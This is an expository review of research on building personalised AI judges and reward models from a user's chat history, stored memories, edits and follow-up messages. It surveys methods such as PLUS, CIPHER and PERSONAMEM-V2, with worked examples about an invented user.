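# Inferring user profiles from chat history and memory for simulated judges

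## What is a judge built from one user's history?

An assistant such as ChatGPT can answer one request in many ways, and its developers need a way to tell which answer is better. They can ask people, or they can ask a second language model, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes two forms of it, in which the judge model either scores a single answer or reads two answers to the same request and picks one. A simulated judge stands in for one particular user. It relies on what that user has written and done before, and a good one rates an answer as she would, even if the average reader would rate it differently.

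Some simulated judges are ordinary language models with instructions in a prompt. Others are reward models, which score answers so that developers can train an assistant towards higher scores. A reward model usually learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one request and a label for the one somebody preferred. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn these labels into scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer y1 to answer y2 at σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where x is the request, r is the score, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

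### Why developers do not simply ask

Most assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but people rarely press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and the paper attributes this to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found an even lower rate in a large Chinese assistant, with 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions.

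Written comments are more common, though how much more depends on what counts as a comment. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a count in which 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They explain this with an idea from social psychology, that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition. They found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, refine or correct an earlier request. Users write these messages for their own purposes, so a developer who could infer preferences from them would not have to interrupt users.

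### What one judge for everybody gets wrong

The Bradley–Terry formula above uses a single r for all raters. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple example of the harm this causes. One user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one. A reward model trained on both users' preferences scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user.

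When users' preferences conflict, a judge that uses one score for everyone follows the larger group. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the tastes of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. It classified 49.9% as preferring expansive answers, 36.0% as preferring concise ones, and the rest as having no clear preference. Nobody asked the users, so these are the model's inferences. Suppose everyone with a preference votes once on a pair of answers that differ only in length. The long answer wins 58% of the votes, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln(49.9/36.0), or about 0.33, higher than the short one. A judge that picks the higher score then picks the long answer even for users who wanted the short one.

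Sorting users into groups does not obviously help. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 study of five countries, participants chose among answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Their choices differed substantially within each country, so a judge for each nationality would still represent people with different preferences.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured how far individuals depart from the average, using 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The paper ranked the models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the pooled one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry ratings.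 The votes come from real people judging for themselves, which is rare in this literature, but the gap between the two averages is a reason for caution. Gârbacea and colleagues read it as a sign that Bradley–Terry picks up individual taste better. Noise would also explain it, because the users had an average of 59 distinct queries each, spread over as many as 20 models, and a ranking from so few votes will correlate weakly with any other.

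*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that there is something individual to learn. The study showed a judge model past judgments by each of 32 trained annotators, in some conditions with the annotator's spoken reasons. The model then predicted that annotator's further judgments up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than it did without this history. The annotators were rating other people's conversations, so the gain may not carry over to predicting what they would want from their own assistant.

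### From history to training signal

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, give the problem a compact form. Each user u has a reward function R_u, and R_u(x, y) is the value she places on answer y to request x. Nobody can observe R_u. What a developer sees is choices: she picks y1 over y2 when R_u(x, y1) is greater than R_u(x, y2). A simulated judge is an attempt to approximate R_u from the traces she has left, and it usually proceeds by a chain of steps:

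raw history → profile p_u → judge's score r(y | x, p_u) → training signal

The raw history may include past conversations, edits and other behaviour, and stored memories, which are short notes an assistant saves about the user and reuses in later conversations. A language model reads this material and writes the profile p_u, a plain-text description of the user that many papers call a persona. The judge receives the profile, a request x and a candidate answer y, and returns the score r(y | x, p_u), where the vertical bar means "given". Developers can then label the higher-scoring of two answers as preferred and train the assistant on the pair, as Jin and colleagues did with WildChat users.

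The history can come from sources other than chats with an assistant. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, wrote profiles from public posts on the social network Bluesky. They had a large model predict how the person behind each profile would respond, such as whether that person would like a given book. They then trained smaller models on those predictions. Their stated motive was to avoid paying for human preference labels.

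Ryan and colleagues name two obstacles to fitting a reward model to a user's own choices instead of writing a profile. First, a user typically supplies only 5 to 15 preference pairs, far too few to train on by themselves. Second, a choice alone doesn't establish why the user made it. Someone who picks the longer of two answers may have liked its length, its tone or a fact that the other answer left out. A profile is a guess at the reason. If the guess is right, it also applies to requests unlike any the user has made before, but a wrong guess carries the error into every later step.

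### An invented user

Take Ruth, who does not exist. She keeps the accounts of a furniture importer and spends her evenings preparing for a statistics exam. At work she wants short answers, and when she studies she wants long ones. Some of her messages from one week:

- Tuesday, 10:12: "Formula to flag invoices more than 30 days overdue. Just the formula."
- Tuesday, 15:40: "Too long, I need two lines for an email."
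- Wednesday, 11:05: "Put this delivery note into Polish."
- Wednesday, 20:50: "Why does the sample variance divide by n − 1? Go slowly."
- Wednesday, 21:15: "Still lost. Can you do it again with actual numbers?"

A language model might draw this profile from them:

> The user works in accounts and wants brief, ready-to-paste answers to work requests. They study statistics in the evenings and want step-by-step explanations with worked numbers. They are also learning Polish.

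The last sentence is an over-inference, a statement about the user that the evidence does not support. Ruth has a Polish supplier. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports the same error in real conversations, where a model inferred from one translation request that the user was learning French.

On Thursday Ruth asks what a p-value of 0.03 means. Answer A defines the term in two sentences. Answer B spends a page working through a run of coin tosses. With the profile in its prompt, the judge scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.8, so it picks B. If the profile had contained only "prefers brief answers", which is all that Tuesday's messages support, the judge would probably have picked A. Jin and colleagues found real users like Ruth in WildChat, who seemed to want step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and quick takeaways in everyday advice.

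### Counting agreement

Researchers usually grade such a judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which it picks the answer the user picked. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose Ruth has chosen between two answers for each of ten requests, taking the short one in all six work pairs and the long one in all four study pairs. A judge with her full profile agrees with her on five of the work pairs and three of the study pairs, and scores 80%. A judge with only the profile "prefers brief answers" gets all six work pairs right and all four study pairs wrong, yet its score of 60% is still better than guessing.

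Ten pairs are also so few that a judge guessing at random would score at least 60% about 38% of the time and at least 80% about 5% of the time. Published accuracies therefore pool pairs from many users, and a decent average can hide users for whom the judge fails, just as the 60% hides Ruth's evenings.

Some studies in this field report percentages that are not pairwise accuracies. He et al. also let their annotators answer "neutral", so guessing gives 33%. Hong et al. showed the judge one answer at a time, without a profile, and asked whether the user's feedback had been good or bad. The best of 26 off-the-shelf models was right 75.3% of the time, but it recognised 89.1% of the good cases and only 61.5% of the bad ones. Verbosity, which Ruth complains about on Tuesday afternoon, was the most common fault in the bad cases.

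Many papers report agreement between two raters as Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Two raters who labelled the mood of developers' messages for Nam and colleagues reached 0.72, and annotators who judged inferred user attributes for Zhang and colleagues reached 0.314.

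All these measures need a right answer to compare with, and often it does not come from the user. Ryan and colleagues used votes that people had cast on their own conversations, but Zhang and colleagues had annotators decide whether a statement about a stranger was justified. In Ma, Gao and colleagues' *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one to satisfy a list of the user's criteria and one to violate it. The answer written to satisfy the criteria counted as preferred. This tests whether a judge can detect the criteria, but it cannot show that the user would have chosen the same answer.

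### Is it true, does it predict, does it help?

Comparing Ruth's profile with her life shows whether it is true, but not whether a judge using it will predict her choices. The line "is learning Polish" is false, yet it does no harm when the judge compares a pair of answers for which language is irrelevant. Even if every word of the profile were true, the judge could still pick the wrong answer because on this particular Thursday she is tired and wants two sentences. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), an early test of judging from profiles, found low and inconsistent agreement with the users themselves.

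A judge can predict fairly well without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues ran their main comparison without showing the judges any profile, and the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, still reached 75.94% accuracy in one of three subject areas. They attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what most readers like. Gemini-3-Flash had also written the answers, which may have helped it. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the profile is true or that the judge used it.

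It is even harder to tell whether training on the judge's verdicts serves the user. Ma and colleagues use "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs and the quality of the assistant trained with it. Training pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that the small sample in the fixed pairs never contained. If Ruth's judge has learned to reward worked examples, her assistant may start to attach one to every evening request, whether or not she wants it.

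Replacing direct feedback (a user's rating, choice or comment on an answer) with a judge's verdicts can also lose information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. For the cases from real conversations where only the revision with the comment fixed the problem, they asked a strong general judge which revision was better. It picked the fixed one in 34% of cases when a large model wrote the revisions, and in 54% when a small one did. The exact figures are uncertain, because another model decided what counted as fixed, and its agreement with human checkers on the real conversations was a kappa of only 0.24. The judge also had no user profile, and the comments concerned faults that would matter to anyone. A profile might help with matters of taste, but it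 seems unlikely to help with a fault that the judge cannot find until the user points it out.

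## How do past conversations and stored memories become a profile?

The simplest method is to show a language model the user's history once and ask for a summary. More complex methods revise the summary as new conversations arrive, or train the model that writes it.

### One pass over the history

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, print the whole prompt they used for such a summary. They were training a model to write a particular person's next message, and the profile was part of what that model read. For each person they set aside a block of history. It held two to four conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries talked with language models and gave feedback on the answers, or two to six threads from Reddit. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, read the block once and filled in five fields:

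- **values**: recurring preferences and irritations
- **verbal quirks**: habits of punctuation, grammar and formatting
- **expression style**: how the person's sentences usually come across
- **length**: how long the person's own messages usually are
- **background**: roles, routines and areas of knowledge that keep coming up

Much of the prompt is about what to leave out. The model may use only the person's own messages as evidence. It must skip one-off opinions, passing moods and the goals of a single conversation, and it may not infer demographics or sensitive attributes. It may not quote even a single word from the person. It writes "unknown" where the evidence is weak.

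These rules would probably keep the false line about Polish out of Ruth's profile, because she asked for a translation only once. But the length field could mislead a judge, because it describes Ruth's own messages, which are short all week. She wants short answers at work and long ones in the evening, so a judge that used the field to decide how long answers should be would score Thursday's worked example too low.

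Wang and colleagues also trained versions of their model on the history alone, on the profile alone, and on both. A second model rated how hard it was to tell the generated messages from the person's real ones, and the three versions scored about the same. The profile-only version was worse at reproducing what the person had said. The five fields therefore seem to preserve how a person writes better than what they say, which is a drawback for a judge when the user's choice depends on an answer's content. Using a larger model to write the profile did not reliably help.

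Repeating the process does not seem to help much either. In *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) used news articles that each user had filed under one of 15 categories. A model wrote a profile of about 250 tokens (words or parts of words) and used it to predict labels the user had already given. It then rewrote the profile to correct its wrong predictions, and kept the new version only if it did no worse. The first profile raised accuracy on new articles from 64.5% to 74.5%. Another user's profile raised it only to 66.5%, so most of the gain came from information about the right person. Further rewrites did not improve accuracy significantly.

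### Notes that accumulate

A one-pass profile starts to go out of date with the user's next conversation. Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT can keep a running list of stored memories instead, and add a note when a conversation contains something that looks worth keeping. Ryan and colleagues built an imitation of this feature for their experiments. By Wednesday night, Ruth's list might read:

- Works with invoices.
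- Needs email text of about two lines.
- Had a delivery note translated into Polish.
- Is studying statistics.

Each update takes the latest conversation and the existing list, and adds any new notes to the list. It discards whatever did not seem useful at the time, often including how the user reacted to an answer. Most of Ruth's notes are facts about her, so a judge would have to infer from "is studying statistics" that she wants a page on p-values.

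If the model only adds notes, the list takes up more of the prompt every month. The alternative is to keep one summary of limited length and rewrite it at each update. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) describe this mathematically in *MaxIM*. At step t, the summariser reads its previous summary z_(t−1), the assistant's last action and the latest message, then writes a new summary z_t of at most K tokens. The target Y_t is whatever the assistant needs to know to do its job, such as the user's current intent. They prove that the expected loss in reward, compared with having the full history, grows at most with the square root of the information about Y_t that the summary loses.

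The summariser does not receive the older messages again, so any detail it drops is lost unless the user repeats it. Suppose Tuesday's summary of Ruth records that she wants short answers but omits that she was at work. When she asks for a long, slow explanation on Wednesday evening, the summariser may treat the request as a change of mind.

### Training the summariser on the user's choices

Neither a one-pass summary nor a list of notes comes with a check that the text helps a judge. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, make that check the training signal. (This is a different group from the one that followed Google's developers.) Their method, PLUS, trains two models together, a summariser that writes the profile and a reward model that reads it. One round goes as follows:

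1. The summariser reads a user's past conversations c and writes a summary z.
2. The reward model reads z and scores two answers to another request, one that the user chose and one that the user rejected.
3. The summariser receives the reward log σ(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)), and reinforcement learning makes summaries with higher rewards more likely.
4. The reward model trains on the same kind of pairs, with the summaries in its input, to score chosen answers above rejected ones.

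A summary of Ruth that mentions only invoices and statistics might result in equal scores for the two p-value answers, which gives a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69. A summary that mentions her wish for worked steps might put the chosen answer two points ahead, which raises the reward to −0.13. If a summary includes "prefers brief answers" and this puts the rejected answer two points ahead, the reward falls to −2.13. Over many rounds, the summariser learns to leave out whatever does not help predict choices.

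Nam and colleagues give an example from a dataset of invented users who like either cats or dogs. An untrained summariser wrote that one user preferred short, factual information. After training, its summary for the same comparison described the user as interested in cats but not dogs.

The main tests also used invented users. In the first test, each user valued either helpfulness or honesty, and in the second, each valued some subset of four qualities. Both tests kept only pairs on which the users disagreed. In the third, models trained on users who liked cats or dogs had to predict choices between birds and rabbits. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent, with the same small reward model throughout.

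| What the reward model knows about the user | Helpful or honest | Four qualities | New animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| A vector of numbers learned from past choices (VPL) | 58.4 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| Example choices | 59.6 | 57.2 | 72.5 |
| A summary by an untrained summariser | 59.9 | 56.9 | 85.8 |
| A summary by PLUS | 69.4 | 62.1 | 93.7 |
| The user's true preference | 69.1 | 70.6 | 100 |

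In the first test, PLUS did as well as a reward model that had the true preference, so its summaries had captured nearly all the relevant information. In the second, it achieved only half of the possible gain. In both tests, it did almost as well when the history was ordinary conversation with no record of choices (68.3% and 62.5%), which matters because most users never leave such a record.

Training the summariser and the reward model together seems to be essential. A trained summariser paired with a frozen reward model scored between 42% and 54%. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries and only the reward model was trained, accuracy in the first test was 59.3%, about the same as with a small untrained summariser.

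The abstract claims a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalised reward model on new users and topics, and Nam and colleagues (2026) repeat the figure in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. None of the accuracies in the main results gives exactly 25%. The closest is the test with new animals, where PLUS beat example choices by 21 points, or 29% in relative terms. The untrained summariser had already reached 85.8%, so more than half of that lead came from summarising at all. PLUS's score of 93.7% is also imprecise, since with three training runs the 95% interval around it extends ten points either way. Another headline figure is a 77% gain over an ordinary reward model on cats and dogs, but the paper's own table implies 126%.

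PLUS had a much smaller advantage with real people. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 PRISM users and predicted their choices in conversations held out from training. PLUS reached 62.9%, against 59.8% for a reward model with no information about the user, 60.1% for one given example choices and 60.4% for VPL. All the personalised reward models did poorly for people who were not in the training data. The invented users had preferences that fit into one sentence, which probably explains much of why PLUS had a larger advantage with them.

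The summaries may still be useful to other models. When GPT-4o judged PRISM answers with a PLUS summary in its prompt, its accuracy rose by 19.5%, though GPT-4.1 gained only 2.9%. GPT-4o also used the summaries to write answers for 308 new users, and these beat its default answers 72% of the time. A reward model given the users' survey responses, not the users themselves, picked the winners.

### A memory that learns what to keep

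*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to the running summary. Its data are conversations that GPT-5 generated for 1,000 invented users, who mostly reveal their preferences in passing. For instance, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions what they like to eat.

The method splits a history of up to 32,000 tokens into chunks of at most 5,000. A small model, Qwen3-4B, reads the first chunk and writes a memory. It then reads each further chunk together with the memory so far, and rewrites the memory within a limit of 2,048 tokens:

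M_i = f(C_i, M_(i−1))

Here C_i is the i-th chunk, M_i is the memory after reading it, and f is the model. After the last chunk, the same model answers a question using only the final memory. It doesn't see the question while reading, so it has to keep what is likely to matter later. In 80% of the training questions, it picks one of four answers, only one of which suits the user. In the rest, it writes its own answer, which three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge. The reward is given only after the model answers, and every rewrite of the memory shares it.

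That makes it hard for the model to learn which rewrite helped. If the final answer is wrong, a good note from the third chunk receives the same low reward as a bad one from the sixth. MaxIM addresses this with a second model that scores each new summary by how much it helps predict the target.

Jiang and colleagues' model still picked the right answer 55.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and judges accepted 60.7% of the answers it wrote itself. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 53.8% and 56.0% when trained to read the full history. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% and 46.2% with the full history, but it had no training on this dataset, so comparing the two versions of Qwen3-4B is fairer.

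OpenAI's untrained models made errors that could easily persist in a stored memory. They averaged 48.9% on preferences that fit a stereotype of the user and 33.0% on preferences that went against one. They scored 17.5% when they had to tell somebody else's preference from the user's own. Ruth's delivery note presents a mild form of this last difficulty, because the Polish reader is her supplier rather than Ruth.

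### Rewarding evidence

Rewards for predicting choices or answering questions don't measure whether a profile is true. For example, a profile could describe Ruth as a patient, curious person who has always loved mathematics, although nothing in her messages supports this. PLUS would still reward that description if it led the reward model to favour worked examples. Jeong and colleagues point out in *MaxIM* that many different summaries can predict the same target equally well, so a model trained only on prediction can invent plausible details that happen to correlate with the target.

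Their remedy is to add a reward for the mutual information between the new summary z and the material h that the summariser has just read. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here it equals H(z) − H(z | h), where H(z) is the variation among summaries in general and H(z | h) is the variation among summaries of the same material. If the model invents details, it will tend to invent different ones each time, which raises H(z | h) and lowers the reward. But h includes the previous summary, so a false detail that has already entered the summary counts as evidence at the next step.

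*Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses searches, clicks and purchases instead of chats, and requires the model to cite its evidence. One model condenses each day's log into short notes about what the user was trying to do. A second model groups several weeks of notes and writes a small profile for each group, with a label, a few descriptions and a list of the notes that support it. For Ruth, this might produce one profile for work and another for study.

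During training the second model generates several candidate sets of profiles, and training shifts it towards the sets that score highest. Three main measures contribute equally to the score:

- **Cohesion** rewards groups whose notes resemble each other more than they resemble the remaining notes. A program computes this from numerical representations of the text.
- **Alignment** is a language model's rating of how many of the listed notes support the profile.
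- **Truthfulness** is a language model's rating of whether the evidence directly supports the label and each description.

Smaller terms discourage groups that are too large or too small and penalise the model for leaving out more than 30% of the notes.

In one of the paper's examples, the model labelled a user of a Korean online service a "practical homemaker and household manager" before training. After training, it wrote "household shopper with frequent Costco use" and dropped two of the seven supporting notes. The first label infers too much about the person's role at home, while the second describes what the person searched for.

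On that service, the system condensed an average of 291 log entries per user to 84 notes and then to about five profiles. GPT-5.1 rated the trained model's truthfulness at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 4.5, given the same instructions without the training, scored 0.77. Training also made the profiles better at predicting behaviour. Choi and colleagues ranked about 44,000 documents by similarity to each profile and checked whether the top 100 included anything the user opened in the following week. They did 74% of the time after training, up from 50% before.

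It is unclear whether truthful profiles predict better. When Choi and colleagues removed truthfulness from the reward, the truthfulness rating fell from 0.89 to 0.84, but the prediction rate fell only from 73.7% to 72.6%. Removing cohesion had a larger effect, lowering the prediction rate to 68.8%. Most of the benefit for prediction therefore seems to come from the rest of the training. The truthfulness ratings were also produced by a model from the logs, and nobody asked the users whether the profiles were right.

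### A short profile or the full history?

A judge could also read the whole history instead of a profile, but doing so for every request uses many tokens. Jiang and colleagues' memory cuts the input for each question from 32,000 tokens to about 2,000. To build that memory, the model has to read the whole history once and repeatedly reread earlier memories. This takes at most about 46,000 tokens, so the total is lower from the second question on.

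Retrieval is a compromise: a program selects the past items most similar to the new request and shows the judge only those. Yoon and colleagues compared it with their 250-token profile, using about 100 tokens per retrieved item. On the news categories, five retrieved items gave 76.5% accuracy and the profile gave 74.5%, a difference of four articles out of 200. Twenty items gave 79.0%. The profile did much worse at predicting how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a product. Its average error was 0.455 stars, hardly better than the 0.500 of a model given no information about the user, while five retrieved reviews reduced the error to 0.285. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a prose description cannot reproduce a person's rating scale as well as actual ratings can. Choosing between two answers may be more like the news task, and scoring each answer may be more like predicting star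 ratings, but neither task involves chat.

PLUS seems to show the opposite, because its summaries beat example choices by ten points in the first test. But in that test the reward model received all the examples, not just the relevant ones, and the new conversations were about other topics. Raw history probably helps most when the user has made a similar request before, while a profile helps more when the request is new, provided it has kept the right generalisation.

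Current models may struggle less with the length alone of a chat history than with interpreting it. Jiang and colleagues lengthened the history from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding irrelevant conversations about code and mathematics, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of OpenAI's models.

A short profile is much easier for the user to check. At an ordinary reading speed, 250 tokens take less than a minute and 32,000 take more than an hour and a half. Ruth would immediately notice the mistaken "is learning Polish" in her profile. If the judge read her raw messages instead, it could make the same mistake each time, and she would have no sentence to correct.

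Changing preferences are difficult for every method. Suppose Ruth passes her exam in June and from then on wants short answers in the evening too. A one-pass profile stays wrong until somebody runs the process again, and even then the older messages may outnumber the new ones. A running list may contain both preferences unless the model deletes the old note. A rewritten memory can replace the old preference, but it may also discard a lasting one because of a single unusual evening. Choi and colleagues build their profiles from a fixed window of two or four weeks, which drops old preferences but also current ones that did not come up during that time. They leave merging new profiles with old ones to future work.

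The full history preserves the order of events, but the judge still has to notice when a preference has changed. When OpenAI's models read the full conversations in Jiang and colleagues' dataset, they scored 35.4% on preferences that had changed and 40.1% on stable ones. The first figure has a margin of error of 10.5 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The PRISM test of PLUS offers no evidence on whether judges notice such changes, because it assumes that a person's preferences stay the same across conversations.

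## What can edits, regenerations and follow-up messages tell about a user?

Most of a user's history is requests, which show what she wanted but not what she thought of the answers. Her reactions are more useful to a judge but harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth deletes the second paragraph of a payment reminder that an assistant drafted for her. She may like short emails, the paragraph may have contained a wrong date, or she may already have told the customer the same thing by phone. The edit is an implicit signal, meaning behaviour that a developer treats as a sign of preference even though the user did not give it as a rating.

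### Learning from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed an early method for turning edits into written preferences. The method, CIPHER, handles each request in six steps:

1. A program turns the request and any attached text into a list of numbers, and finds the one or five most similar earlier requests.
2. If there are several, a language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description.
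3. The assistant writes its answer with this description in the prompt.
4. The user edits the answer. The edit cost is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the assistant's version to the user's.
5. If the cost is above a threshold, the model writes a new preference that best explains the edit. Otherwise it keeps the description it has just used.
6. The program stores the preference together with the request.

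For Ruth, the store might link the payment reminder to "two lines, no pleasantries". CIPHER would find this entry the next time she asks for an email. Because it always uses the nearest entries, however distant, it would also apply this one to her first statistics question if the store held nothing closer. If she is then too tired to edit the two-line explanation, CIPHER treats the unedited answer as a success and stores the preference for brevity with that question.

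Gao and colleagues tested the method on summaries and emails, with 200 documents for each. GPT-4 played the user and had a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news. GPT-4 first decided whether an answer already met the preference, and edited only the answers that didn't. When asked to edit straight away, it always changed something. The table shows how many tokens the simulated user edited per document on average.

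| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 241 | 156 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 290 | 134 |
| Five similar past edits, shown as examples (best version) | 193 | 155 |
| CIPHER (best version) | 165 | 42 |
| The true preference | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than using no preference. A judge would make the same mistake if it applied Ruth's taste in emails to her studies.

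Less editing did not always mean a more accurate inferred preference. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference resembled the true one more than it resembled those for other types of document. The version of CIPHER that needed the least editing for emails passed only 36% of the time, the lowest rate of the four versions. Guessing would pass 25% of the time.

The paper also includes a small test in which three people edited a mixture of summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. However, the researchers had given them the preference to follow, so nobody in the study edited a text to suit their own taste.

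### What people do when they edit

Simulated editors are a poor guide to real ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the experiment with GPT-4o as the editor, and then with 30 people. Both groups revised summaries of Wikipedia articles for an assigned audience, so this didn't test personal taste either. When the audience was children, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88.

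One group of eight people used an assistant that kept a running list of preferences inferred from their edits. All eight seem to have mainly cut sentences and rewritten little. The model correctly noted that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it did not record the lengths, and later summaries were no shorter. It also wrote little about which parts people had removed or why. Only this group's summaries needed less editing over time, but Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method because they saw signs of fatigue.

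Edit distance was also a weak measure of satisfaction. Participants rated each summary before revising it, and the correlation between rating and edit distance was only −0.32. That is plausible, since a person can fix a bad summary by deleting one false sentence, or rework a decent one out of habit.

An unedited answer is even harder to interpret. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who had not changed the first summary, because they assumed that it always needed changes and that these people weren't taking the task seriously. A developer who sees only an unedited answer cannot tell whether the user was satisfied or did not bother to edit it. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) raises a similar objection to Gao and colleagues' simulated user, calling its yes-or-no check on whether an answer matches a preference "inherently ambiguous". For instance, an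 answer may have the bullet points a user wants but the wrong tone.

Even a careful edit may not show what the user would ideally want, because the draft influences her and she may stop as soon as the text is acceptable. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers three ways to use edits: treating the edited text as preferred to the draft, having a model imitate the edited text, and penalising the draft according to how much the user changed. None was always best, and a combination worked best in the two domains tested. For a simulated judge, treating the edit as preferred to the draft seems safest. Ruth's two-line reminder, for example, suited her better than the draft, even if she would have written something else from scratch.

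### Regenerating, leaving and staying

A user who regenerates an answer reveals even less. She may dislike the answer, want to see an alternative, or have received only part of it because the connection failed. If she keeps the second answer, a developer could record that she preferred it to the first, but she may have run out of patience.

The closest equivalent in WildChat is a repeated request that adds nothing new. These requests are ambiguous. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user asked for 20 themes for a summer camp, then for 20 more that were creative, and then wrote "give me 20 more". They class the last message as a re-attempt without feedback. The user may have disliked the second list, or liked it enough to want more of the same.

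It is just as hard to know why a user leaves. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) treated the end of a conversation as a sign that the last reply was poor. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) points out that people may leave such a system because they have the answer they wanted. Both can be true, since the first paper studied a social chatbot and the second concerns looking things up. Ruth's case fits the second explanation, because she leaves as soon as she has her formula.

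Pang and colleagues' experiment is an early warning about rewarding engagement. They used 3.1 million replies by Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and the messages people wrote back. They trained classifiers to predict how a person would react to a reply, for example whether the person would answer, write at least 20 words, or respond with joy in at least five words. The chatbot then drafted 20 replies and picked the one with the highest predicted score.

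Picking replies that people were likely to answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17.0% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9.0% to 12.5%. Human raters did not prefer these replies to the original chatbot's. Optimising for messages of at least 20 words left the share of controversial replies at 17.0% but raised the share of unfriendly ones to 12.5%, though raters preferred these replies by 12 percentage points. Optimising for joy reduced controversial replies to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6.0%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot kept people writing by provoking them. A profile could lead to a similar mistake. If Ruth writes her longest messages when she is confused, a judge that treats length as a sign of approval will favour confusing answers.

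Behaviour without words can also help reveal a user's preferences. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. A reward model that used these signals reached 64% accuracy, against 55% for one that used only the text. However, the PERSONAJUDGE study found that interface telemetry made its judge less accurate.

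### How common is feedback in follow-up messages?

Follow-up messages should be more informative than clicks because users can explain what they want, but they are often brief. According to Sharma and colleagues, WildFeedback, an earlier project that extracted preferences from ChatGPT conversations, got most of its usable material from short retries and terse follow-ups.

Estimates of how many follow-ups contain feedback vary widely, even for the same collection of conversations. In Jin and colleagues' study, GPT-4o classed 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as re-attempts with feedback, 4.77% as re-attempts without feedback and 1.25% as praise. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to sort 10,000 follow-ups from a larger release of WildChat. It classed about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

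Some of the difference comes from the percentages having different denominators. Jin and colleagues count all user messages, including the 27.07% that open a conversation and so cannot be reactions to an answer. The table leaves out these opening messages.

| Type of follow-up | Jin and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, correction or complaint | 36.4% | 17% |
| Same request, nothing added | 6.5% | no separate class |
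| Praise | 1.7% | 1% |
| Anything else | 55.4% | 82% |

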